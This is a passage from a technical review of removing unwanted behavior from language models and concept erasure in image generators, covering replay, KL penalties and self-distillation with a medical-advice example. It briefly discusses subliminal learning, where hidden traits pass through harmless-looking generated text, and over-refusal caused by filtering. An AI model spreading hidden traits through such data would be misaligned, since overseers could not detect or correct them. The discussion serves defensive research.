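A model can keep an ability that doesn't appear in the replay text, though. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o label 2,000 of Llama 3 8B's self-dialogues and found that only 5% involved math, logic or code. When they removed all such dialogues and trained again, Llama scored 73.7% on GSM8K, compared with 74.2% with them and 65.6% without replay. Qwen2.5-7B also kept its full math score.

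They attribute much forgetting to style. When the model adapts to the unfamiliar format of new training data, this disturbs weights that many abilities share. Any text in the model's own style would counteract that change. But math is not a rare ability for these models, and GPT-4o may have missed some of the math, so the result doesn't show that replay would protect something like a minority language, whose words appear nowhere in the replay text.

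*A Deafening Silence* (2026) gives a reason to worry about such words. It traces forgetting to the output embeddings (the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token) of tokens missing from the fine-tuning data. At each position, next-token training raises the score of the token that appears and lowers the scores of all the others, so a token that never appears is lowered slightly every time and never raised.

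Comparing full probabilities should help here. By the formula above, the gradient for a token's logit is $p_\theta(v)-p_{\theta^*}(v)$, so if the edit makes a token less likely than in the original model, training raises its probability again, even if the token never appears in the replay text. This correction applies only in contexts that occur in the replay text, so the model could still lose an ability that requires an unusual context.

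The developer can also prompt the model for particular abilities, as GR-SAP does for safety. The medical developer could request text in every language the service supports and about every drug on a public list. This protects the abilities the developer can name, but others may be lost.

### Unwanted behavior in the samples

Replay preserves the original model's faults along with its abilities. The KL penalty is zero only when the edited model matches the original, including its dangerous advice. If the samples contain that advice, the replay loss makes it more likely, while the edit is meant to make it less likely.

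GR-SAP shows how much this can matter. The table below shows the average percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning with three treatments of the generated data:

| Generated safety data | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 5.91 | 0.55 |
| Filtered, unsafe answers removed | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| Filtered, unsafe answers revised | 0.58 | 0.50 |

With no safety data, 6.28% of Llama 3's answers were harmful, and adding unprocessed data hardly helped. Removing the unsafe answers helped a little, but revising them accounted for most of the improvement. Fang and colleagues explain that the unsafe answers are difficult cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and that the revised answers teach the model something new. Revised answers also make up as much as half of the safety examples, although fewer than a tenth of the generated answers are unsafe. For OLMo 2, which was already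 safe, processing the data made almost no difference.

The classifier's accuracy limits how well the revision step works. One of the paper's examples of a failure is Llama 3 agreeing to write a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider that a reasonable request, and training the model to refuse it could cause over-refusal.

The classifier is the hard part for the medical developer, because an existing safety classifier can recognize instructions for violence but probably not a wrong dose of a blood thinner. The developer could pay a physician to check the medical advice in the replay text, or delete all of it, which would also remove the protection for good medical advice. Context-free text would probably contain little advice of any kind, so filtering it by topic might lose very little.

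Even careful filtering may not stop generated text from passing on unwanted traits. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which researchers prompt a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes shows the same obsession.

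In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found the same effect in ordinary prose. A teacher model prompted to love an animal paraphrased unrelated text, and training on the paraphrases raised the student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Filtering by content would not remove such text.

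Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. One theory is that the student must start from the same weights as the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank training instead, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that neither shared weights nor LoRA is necessary. In synthetic replay, the teacher is the original model and the student starts as an exact copy of it, which favors the effect under any of these accounts. Harmless-looking replay text might therefore carry some of the unwanted behavior back into the edited model. The size of this risk is unknown, because the experiments gave models a new trait and didn't test whether replay restores one that an edit has removed.

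### Evidence from removing behavior

Most of these experiments add a skill or preserve safety rather than remove a behavior. Learning Verilog rarely conflicts with replayed text about Cinderella, but an edit to stop a model from giving dangerous advice conflicts directly with any replayed text that contains such advice, and perhaps with good advice that shares its features.

The few studies that combine unlearning with generated data mostly use it for purposes other than replacing the retain data. *Reveal and Release* (2025) generates the forget set by prompting the model to reveal what it knows about the target, but still trains on a separate retain set. *GUARD* (2025) has GPT-4 write a synthetic retain set that shares only the format and topic of the real one, and uses it to estimate how strongly each forget example's gradient overlaps with the gradients of the data to keep. When the unlearning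 method used with *GUARD* includes a retain loss, it still trains on the real retain data.

*DISCERN* (2026) comes closest to replay for removal, but it works on image classifiers. It uses a probability distribution to describe the original model's representations of each class, which presumably requires examples of every class beforehand. During the edit, it samples synthetic representations only for the classes to keep. Because the loss covers all the classes, each synthetic example also lowers the scores of the classes to forget.

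This makes use of the same downward push that *A Deafening Silence* identifies as a cause of forgetting. Leaving dangerous advice out of a language model's replay text might similarly help to remove it. But dangerous advice uses the same words as good advice, so the push would affect both, unlike in a classifier, which has a separate output for each class.

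## Using the original model as a teacher

The frozen original model is a natural teacher for the edited model because it still has every ability worth keeping. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's output probabilities or its answers. But this teacher also has the fault that the edit should remove, so a student that matched it exactly would give the same dangerous advice. Before training the student, the developer has to discard the teacher's bad answers or give the teacher information that helps it answer better.

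### The closest corrected model

Take a single prompt. Let $P(y)$ be the original model's probability for the answer $y$, let $S$ be the set of acceptable answers, and let $p$ be the total probability of the unacceptable ones. A fully corrected model $q$ gives probability only to answers in $S$. One candidate is the original model conditioned on not producing an unwanted answer:

$$P_S(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-p}\quad\text{for } y \text{ in } S.$$

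The reverse KL from the original model to any corrected model then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{y\in S}q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{(1-p)\,P_S(y)}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P_S)-\ln(1-p).$$

The last term is the same for every corrected model, and the first is zero only when $q=P_S$. The conditioned model is therefore the closest one to the original that never gives an unwanted answer, which *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) also proves. Its distance from the original is $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the original model's probability of giving an unwanted answer, so removing a rare fault requires very little change. The distance is 0.02 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) when $p=0.02$ and 0.92 nats when $p=0.6$.

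In the earlier example with three answers to chest pain, the original model recommends an antacid with probability 0.5, lying down with 0.4 and an ambulance with 0.1. Conditioning on not recommending the antacid keeps the other two answers in their original proportions, giving 0.8 for lying down and 0.2 for the ambulance, whereas gradient ascent gave 0.96 and 0.04. The conditioned model is still dangerous because the developer excluded only one of the two bad answers. Excluding both leaves only the ambulance, at a distance of 2.30 nats from the original model.

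Forward KL can't measure the size of a complete removal, because it is infinite whenever the edited model never gives an answer that the original sometimes gave, however much or little else the edit changes. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the value is finite but can be large. For example, if an edit cuts the probability of an unwanted answer from 0.6 to one in a million and keeps the other answers in proportion, the forward KL is 7.6 nats, nearly all of it from the change the developer wanted.

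### Sampling, discarding and training

The developer can train on $P_S$ without calculating it, by having the original model generate answers and discarding the unwanted ones. The remaining answers are samples from $P_S$. Ordinary next-token training on them minimizes the forward KL from $P_S$ to the edited model, by the same argument as for synthetic replay. This KL is finite because $P_S$ assigns unwanted answers zero probability.

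Getting one acceptable answer takes $1/(1-p)$ samples on average. That is barely more than one when $p=0.02$, 2.5 when $p=0.6$, and ten for the chest-pain prompt. If the original model never answers a prompt acceptably, the method has no training data for that prompt.

The harder requirement is a reliable detector of bad answers. If a detector catches a fraction $d$ of them and never rejects a good one, the share of bad answers in the training data is

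$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If the detector catches 90% of faulty answers ($d=0.9$), a fault that occurs in 2% of the original answers remains in 0.2% of the training data, but one that occurs in 60% remains in 13%. The detector may also reject good answers. If it rejects 5% of them and the fault occurs in 2% of answers, nearly three quarters of the discarded answers are good. If these have something in common, such as mentioning an overdose, the edited model may learn to avoid that subject.

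For the medical developer, the detector is probably a physician, perhaps with a program that picks out the answers most worth checking.

### Whether a small KL means little forgetting

A small distance is useful only if it predicts how much the model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, and used six unrelated tests to measure earlier abilities. Among models that performed similarly on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less.

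To look for the cause, they used a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a small network to recognize pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could be perfectly accurate with many different sets of label probabilities. Forgetting, measured on the clothes, followed a single curve when plotted against the forward KL from the original network on the digits. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation ($R^2=0.96$), compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the fit with KL explained 71%.

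This would be very useful when the original training data is unavailable, because the measurement uses only inputs from the new task. The medical developer could calculate it on the 500 prompts.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested the conditioned target directly only on the digits, a task small enough to allow it. They trained a network on labels drawn from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original network, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Their paper defines "closest" by forward KL, which is infinite if the original gave any wrong label some probability. Leaving the wrong labels out of the sum avoids this, and the closest distribution is again $P_S$.

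In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting in language models. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on MMLU questions with answers from a larger model, its accuracy rose by 11.1 points but fell by an average of 38.5 points on other tasks, which included two safety tests. With the reinforcement learning method GRPO, its accuracy rose by 14.6 points and its other scores didn't fall. But their evidence linking KL to forgetting is weaker. Across their models, methods and datasets, the correlation between the two was only 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

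Some of the individual results are hard to reconcile with a general law. A Qwen model with a KL of 3.0 lost 14 points on other tasks, while a Llama model with a KL of 70.6 lost none. The two runs used different training tasks, and combining tasks with answers of different lengths may have weakened the correlation. KL may still help to rank several edits of the same model on the same prompts, but no single KL value is enough to establish that an edit is safe.

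### Fresh samples matter

Chen and colleagues also tested a method very close to sampling, discarding and training. They had each original model generate five answers per prompt, then fine-tuned it on the correct ones for two passes. The models still forgot a great deal. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own correct MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 after training on a larger model's answers.

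Although the training data came from the conditioned target, a few fixed answers per prompt are a poor sample of a distribution over long texts, and the model can learn their exact wording. This may explain the apparent contradiction with the derivation. The measured KL supports this. It was 39.3 after training on the fixed answers and 4.1 after GRPO, so the fine-tuned model had probably moved well past its target.

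Generating new answers at the start of every pass largely solved the problem. In tests on two Qwen models, this version matched or beat the accuracy of training on a larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. *RL's Razor* includes a related experiment on science questions, in which the source of the answers affected forgetting more than whether training included negative examples. Models that continually generated new answers and trained only on the correct ones preserved earlier abilities about as well as models that also learned from their errors. A method that used both right and wrong answers from other models caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

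The medical developer should therefore alternate between sampling and training. With five answers to each of the 500 prompts, the physician would have 2,500 answers to check in every round.

### The cost of a KL penalty

Instead of discarding bad answers, the developer can give each acceptable answer a reward of 1 and each bad one a reward of 0, and subtract $\beta$ times the reverse KL from the original model. From the general solution that Chen and colleagues give for this objective, the best model still produces an unwanted answer with probability

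$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the fault's probability approaches zero and the model approaches $P_S$. With a stronger penalty, the result depends heavily on how common the fault was. At $\beta=1$, a fault with a probability of 2% falls to 0.7%, but one with a probability of 60% falls only to 36%. At $\beta=0.2$, they fall to 0.01% and 1%. The penalty therefore interferes more with large changes than with small ones.

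The same trade-off applies if a developer uses a KL penalty to keep narrow training from causing emergent misalignment. A penalty measured on the training prompts discourages every change in the model's answers, including the intended one. Measuring the penalty on unrelated prompts, or mixing in text generated by the original model, interferes less with the intended change but preserves the model's behavior only on the kinds of text the developer includes.

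An explicit penalty may also add little when the model already trains on its own newly generated answers. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty ($\beta=0.05$) and without one, and found a similar balance between learning and forgetting in every case except training the Llama models to follow instructions.

### Which direction of KL suits removal

Reverse KL is attractive for unlearning when a student learns from a corrected teacher. It averages over the student's answers, so it puts the most weight on what the student still does wrong. If the corrected teacher reveals an unwanted fact with probability 0.001 and the student reveals it with probability 0.5, the reverse KL is 2.76 nats and the forward KL is 0.69 nats.

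Reverse KL penalizes lost variety only lightly. If the teacher splits evenly between two good answers and the student gives one of them 99.9% of the time, reverse KL is 0.69 and forward KL is 2.76. A developer could therefore use reverse KL on the forget set and forward KL on text that represents everything else.

If the teacher gives an unwanted answer zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite as long as the student can still produce that answer. In practice, the teacher has to leave such answers a very small probability. Maximizing the KL-penalized objective above does this automatically, since it is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to this softened version of $P_S$.

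Chen and colleagues show with a simulation that whether reverse KL causes more forgetting than forward KL depends on the model, although the lost variety suggests that it should cause more. They represented old knowledge and a new task as separate bell curves and trained a simple model to cover the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, reverse KL lost slightly more of the old knowledge than forward KL (0.70 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the model had two bell curves, one for each task, reverse KL moved only the one for the new task and kept the old knowledge almost intact, while forward KL lost 0.12. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was further away.

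### Self-distillation from a demonstration

A detector can only choose among answers the model already gives. In self-distillation, the developer instead improves the teacher by adding something useful to its prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduce a version called SDFT, which works as follows:

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
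2. The teacher, which is the same model or a slowly updated average of its recent weights, receives the question together with an expert's demonstration of a good answer.
3. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

After training, the student should answer as if it had seen a demonstration. The student always trains on its own fresh text, so the method needs neither a reward nor a detector. In theory the loss is the reverse KL over whole answers, but forward KL at each token worked best in practice.

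A good teacher has to improve on the original model while staying close to it. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% when given a demonstration. The model with the demonstration, which serves as the teacher, was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. In a longer experiment, a single model trained with SDFT learned three skills in a row with little loss of the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill deteriorated once training moved to the next.

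The most relevant result for the medical developer comes from Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model trained on medical questions whose demonstrations contained no reasoning:

| Model | Medical accuracy (%) | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.2 | 4,612 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5 | 3,273 |
| SDFT | 43.7 | 4,180 |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to copy the short demonstrations, and it became worse at medicine. The SDFT teacher had the information in the demonstration but still reasoned in the original model's style.

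SDFT used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. On science questions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did better, by four and seven points respectively. The researchers also say the method struggles when the desired behavior differs fundamentally from what the model normally does, for example when a model that doesn't write a chain of thought is trained to write one.

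SDFT was less successful in Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their own method, gold-conditioned distillation, also shows the teacher a correct answer, but compares teacher and student on the text of that correct answer instead of the student's attempt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to use tools and averaged its scores on five general tests:

| Model | Tool use (%) | General tests (%) |
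|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| SDFT | 35.1 | 66.0 |
| Gold-conditioned distillation | 67.0 | 64.8 |

With SDFT, the model kept its general scores but got worse at the task it was training on. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the student's early attempts are often wrong, and that the teacher's probabilities are noisy guidance partway through a wrong answer. SDFT also didn't always preserve general ability better than ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the general average was 59.1% after SDFT and 60.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who uses self-distillation should therefore check that the target behavior is gone as carefully as they check for damage to other behavior.

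### Self-distillation from feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replace the demonstration with feedback on the student's own attempt. Their method, SDPO, suits a developer who has examples of the model failing but no expert answers. The feedback can be an error message, a comment, or a successful answer from another of the model's attempts. SDPO gives the teacher the question and the feedback, then calculates the probability that the teacher assigns to each token of the student's attempt, without having the teacher write anything new.

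For a possible next token $v$, the training signal is

$$\ln\frac{p_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the student's answer so far. The signal is negative if the feedback makes the token less likely. In one example, a model wrote a short function to list the numbers up to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher agreed with most of the function and disagreed mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range. GRPO, by contrast, rewards or penalizes all the tokens in an answer equally. Correcting only the decisive tokens is what the medical developer needs when one wrong dose appears in an otherwise good answer.

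Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and averaged its scores on four tests of other abilities:

| Model | Programming (%) | Other abilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the teacher's successful answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SDPO learned the most and forgot the least of the three methods, although it still lost about a point. Weak models benefited less, as with SDFT, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

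Adding the student's failed attempt to the feedback in the teacher's prompt made the teacher repeat that attempt more often. Its new solutions produced the same output on the programming tests as the failed attempt in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when the prompt left the attempt out. The trained student was also less accurate, at 44.5% instead of 48.3%. A developer who shows the teacher a dangerous answer, even with a note that it is wrong, may therefore make similar answers more likely.

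### Greater forgetting and collapse

In July 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, reported much worse results for SDPO. After training a model on math, they compared its scores on competition math (AIME), science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles:

| Model | Math (the target) | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.7 | 62.9 | 81.6 |
| GRPO | 44.7 | 62.8 | 80.8 |
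| SDPO, frozen teacher | 56.4 | 58.7 | 74.5 |
| SDPO, then partly reversed | 50.2 | 61.6 | 79.4 |

SDPO taught the model far more math but damaged its science and logic. The damage added up when Wang and colleagues trained the model on math, science, tool use and programming in turn. By the end, SDPO's math score had fallen back to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with the original model's 48.9%. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model's scores collapsed to near zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

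These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Hübotter and colleagues, who trained on a single task and tested different abilities. But they show that fresh samples from the student aren't enough to prevent forgetting, because the target also matters. A teacher that follows the student closely can pick up its odd patterns and reinforce them. Wang and colleagues also found that the worst losses tended to be on tasks moderately similar to the training task. Very similar tasks usually improved, and very different ones were mostly unharmed.

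Their theoretical explanation uses the same equation as the conditioned target. Suppose a teacher $T$ always answers acceptably. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,P)=-\ln(1-p)+\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,P_S).$$

The second term is the extra distance the student must move because the teacher's acceptable answers differ from the original model's in style, format or content. Wang and colleagues prove a more general version for teachers that sometimes fail. If distance causes forgetting, this extra distance should cause more of it.

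Some of the extra distance may be worthwhile, though. In the chest-pain example, suppose the developer excludes only the antacid answer, so the closest corrected model recommends lying down with probability 0.8. A teacher that recommends the ambulance with probability 0.9 and lying down with probability 0.1 is much safer, although it is 1.84 nats from the original and the closest corrected model is only 0.69 nats away.

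### Fixes and later theory

Wang and colleagues tested two remedies. They replaced the constantly moving teacher with one that stayed frozen for ten steps before each update. For the fastest-moving teacher, this raised the average score across five tests, measured after math training, from 65.3% to 71.8%. They also reversed part of the edit after training. The last row of the table above shows the result of keeping only the 16 strongest components of each weight matrix's change, at half strength. This recovered most of the lost performance in science and logic but gave up about a quarter of the gain in math.

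A September 2026 method limits the teacher's influence during training. Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, set a target between the student and the teacher at each token. If $p_S$ and $p_T$ are their next-token probabilities, the target is proportional to

$$p_S^{\,1-\lambda}\,p_T^{\,\lambda}.$$

The method chooses $\lambda$ separately at each token so that the target contains a set amount of the teacher's information. For example, if the student gives the right token a probability of 0.1, the teacher gives it 0.9, and only one other token is possible, $\lambda=0.5$ produces a target probability of 0.5 for the right token. Many small steps can add up to a large one, so the method also penalizes the forward KL from the frozen original model.

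Khamis and colleagues tested four models on two tasks each. Their method learned more than SDFT in seven of the eight cases and matched it in the other. On tests of earlier abilities, 73% of its scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52% for the best alternative. However, that penalty would counteract the edit on the medical developer's 500 prompts, so the developer should apply it only to other text.

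Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a theory of when self-distillation preserves old skills. They represent reasoning as a path through a network of steps and assume that the teacher's hint specifies only the few difficult steps. Self-distillation then changes the model only at those steps, while supervised fine-tuning changes every step on the path and can overwrite steps that an older task needs. They prove that, under these conditions, self-distillation doesn't make the model forget earlier tasks.

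The theory makes the strong assumption that related tasks never need different choices at the same difficult step. An edit to medical advice could easily violate this assumption, since similar symptoms may require different responses. Uemura and Suzuki also point out that an update that leaves most of the model unchanged leaves some of its original errors in place, which is a drawback when the goal is to remove a behavior. Their small experiment, in which Qwen3-1.7B learned algebra and then probability, broadly supports the theory but doesn't test the removal of a behavior.

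### Building a teacher from bad examples

The medical developer has 500 bad answers and no demonstrations. Several things could take a demonstration's place in the teacher's prompt:

- A general instruction, such as one to recommend emergency care for certain symptoms and never to exceed the labeled dose of a drug.
- A physician's short comment on what each bad answer got wrong, without the answer itself.
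- A safe answer that the original model gave to the same prompt in another attempt, once a physician has approved it.

The general instruction takes the least work, but it is likely to miss unusual errors. Comments take more, though writing "chest pain with sweating needs an ambulance" is much quicker than writing a full reply. The approved answers need no new writing, and using them follows the same principle as SDPO's use of successful attempts.

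The developer can test each option before changing any weights by having the original model answer the 500 prompts with the added information. If a physician still finds dangerous advice in a tenth of the answers, distillation will probably teach the student to give it too. If the answers are good, the developer could leave a general instruction in the service's prompt instead of distilling. Distillation makes more sense when the instruction is too long or too easy for users to override, or when the information differs for every prompt.

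For harmless prompts, the teacher should be the original model with nothing added to its prompt. A warning about dangerous doses could make it refuse a harmless question about a detective novel, and the student would learn that refusal. None of the SDFT or SDPO experiments combined a corrected teacher for bad prompts with an uncorrected one for everything else, so the best balance between them is unknown.

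### Traits that pass from teacher to student

A student can learn more from a teacher than the developer intended. In one easily noticed case, SDFT students sometimes began their answers with "Based on the text..." because their teachers had received a text, although the students had not. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens of each answer mostly stopped this, but the researchers describe the fix as a heuristic.

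Other traits can pass from teacher to student through harmless-looking text, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. Discarding bad answers one at a time can't remove a trait that appears only in the statistics of many acceptable answers. The conditioned target preserves such a trait by design, because it keeps all acceptable answers in their original proportions. For example, if the original model gives dangerous advice because it generally tends to reassure patients, the filtered answers could still teach the student to be too reassuring.

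## Removing concepts from image generators

The same problem is easier in image generators because the unwanted concept usually has a name, such as that of an artist or a cartoon character, while dangerous medical advice has none. Damage is also easier to see in a picture. Researchers have edited image generators without the original training data for years, and their results show which other concepts an edit damages if they aren't protected.

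A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over a few dozen steps. At each step, a neural network predicts the noise in the current picture, and the program removes some of it. The network makes this prediction twice, with the prompt and without it. The difference between the two is the prompt's contribution, which the program multiplies, often by about 7.5, to make the picture follow the prompt more closely.

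### Erasing a concept from its name

An early and influential method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), reverses this guidance. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced it for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Let $x_t$ be the partly denoised picture at step $t$, $c$ the name of the unwanted concept, and $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$ the noise prediction of a frozen copy of the original model. When the prompt is $c$, ESD trains the edited model to predict

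$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\right].$$

The first term is the prediction without a prompt. The bracket is the concept's contribution, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the edit pushes against it. If, at some point in the picture, the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 when prompted with the concept's name, the target is −0.1 when $\eta=1$ and −0.7 when $\eta=3$. The formula comes from dividing the original model's probability for a picture by $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^\eta$, so the more clearly a picture shows the concept, the less likely it becomes.

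ESD needs no image dataset because the model being edited generates partly denoised images from the concept's name and trains on those. Training minimizes the squared distance to a definite target, so the loss can't fall forever as it does in gradient ascent. But every training prompt is the name of the unwanted concept, and the loss has no term that preserves other concepts.

To measure the damage to other concepts, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time and used an image classifier to identify the objects in the generated images. Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and to 63.2% on the other nine. Erasing French horns did the most damage, lowering accuracy on the other objects, which included golf balls and parachutes, from 75.8% to 49.4%. Churches were hard to erase, as the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the building.

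A larger $\eta$ removes more of the target concept but also does more damage to other concepts. When the target was nudity, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of cases and reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta=10$ removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%. The 7% loss did not show up in a standard test of image quality on 30,000 everyday captions, where the $\eta=1$ model scored slightly better than the original.

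The damage also depends on which weights the developer trains. Training only the layers that read the prompt removed Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt named him. Training the other layers also removed parts of his style from other artists' work, but it was better at removing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Later methods often train the model to replace the unwanted concept with a chosen substitute, such as "art" for an artist's name. Researchers don't agree on which kind of substitute is best, according to *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (Novello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026). A similar substitute gives sensible pictures, but later training can bring the erased concept back more easily. An unrelated one makes the erasure more durable but produces pictures that don't fit the prompt. *All but One* (2023) reports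 that a broad substitute can also affect nearby concepts.

Novello and colleagues also show that the usual squared error is a KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width. Replacing the KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance multiplies each example's gradient by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the squared error. At $d=3$, the gradient is 5% of its usual size, so badly fitting examples can't dominate training. This version consistently did better than squared error in their tests, but like the bounded losses for language models, it doesn't specify which other concepts the model should keep.

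### Editing the layers that read the prompt

Text enters a diffusion model through cross-attention layers. Two matrices turn the embedding $c$ of each word into a key, which determines where in the picture the word has an effect, and a value, which determines what it adds there. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new matrices directly, without training. Their method, UCE, minimizes

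$$\sum_{c\in E}\lVert Wc-v_c^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c\in K}\lVert Wc-W_0c\rVert^2,$$

where $W_0$ is an original matrix, $E$ the list of concepts to erase, and $K$ the list to keep. The target $v_c^*$ is the original matrix's output for a substitute. The solution is

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c\in E}v_c^*c^\top+\sum_{c\in K}W_0cc^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{c\in E}cc^\top+\sum_{c\in K}cc^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The sum of $cc^\top$ over the kept concepts serves the same purpose as the preservation covariance in MEMIT, but it is computed from a list of names instead of a sample of text.

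On the same ten objects, UCE lowered accuracy on the erased object to 2.6% without being given a list of concepts to keep, while accuracy on the others rose slightly to 79.8%. The objects have little in common, so this is little evidence of how erasing a concept affects similar concepts.

UCE also has a limit on how much it can remove. In another test, the researchers erased some of 1,000 artists and listed the rest as concepts to keep. They then generated pictures from everyday captions. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and FID measures the distance between two collections of images, here generated pictures and real photos:

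| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 31.2 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

After the edit removed 500 artists, the model failed at ordinary images unrelated to art, even though the edit explicitly protected 500 other artists. The researchers suggest that the model needs to retain a minimum number of artists to generate images well.

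### Why neighbors suffer

AdaVD, a 2025 method, leaves the weights alone and edits the values while the model runs. If $t$ is the value vector for the unwanted concept and $v$ the value vector for a word in the prompt, the full edit is

$$v'=v-\frac{\langle t,v\rangle}{\langle t,t\rangle}\,t.$$

This removes the component of $v$ along $t$. But $t$ also contains structure that other concepts share, as Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) point out in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*. For example, Snoopy's vector contains both what makes him Snoopy and what makes a picture look like a cartoon, and a celebrity's vector includes the general features of a face.

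Suppose the vectors have three components, for cartoon style, dog features and Snoopy's own look. Snoopy is (1, 1, 1) and a generic cartoon is (1, 0, 0). Erasing Snoopy's full direction changes the generic cartoon to about (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). It loses a third of its cartoon style and moves away from dogs, although it had no dog features to remove. Erasing Snoopy damages the generic cartoon because the two share a feature, much as shared features spread damage between a language model's gradients.

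### EraseBench

Two benchmarks from 2025 measure this damage. The first, EraseBench, comes from *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) and uses more than 100 concepts. Each test erases one concept, then prompts the model for related concepts it should still be able to draw. The benchmark covers four relationships: objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, members of the same category (goldfish and guppies), and familiar pairs (sun and moon). Each concept has more than ten prompts, and the model generates ten images for each.

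The researchers tested ESD, UCE and three methods from 2024 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often CLIP, used as a classifier, recognized the requested concept, in percent:

| Model | Erased objects | Similar objects | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 |
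| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 |

UCE best preserved concepts similar to the target, but it erased the target least. The other four methods all lost about 20 points on similar objects. Models edited to remove koalas could no longer draw a tree kangaroo accurately, and erasing the painter Bosch made models worse at reproducing Altdorfer's style.

AdvUnlearn did badly on similar artists even though it trains on a retain set of everyday captions. Such captions rarely mention painters, so they do little to protect similar painters. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, criticize tests that use everyday captions on the same grounds, because most of the captions are only weakly related to the erased concept. They propose testing concepts with a similar shape or context, for example by checking whether a model that has forgotten guns can still draw a camera.

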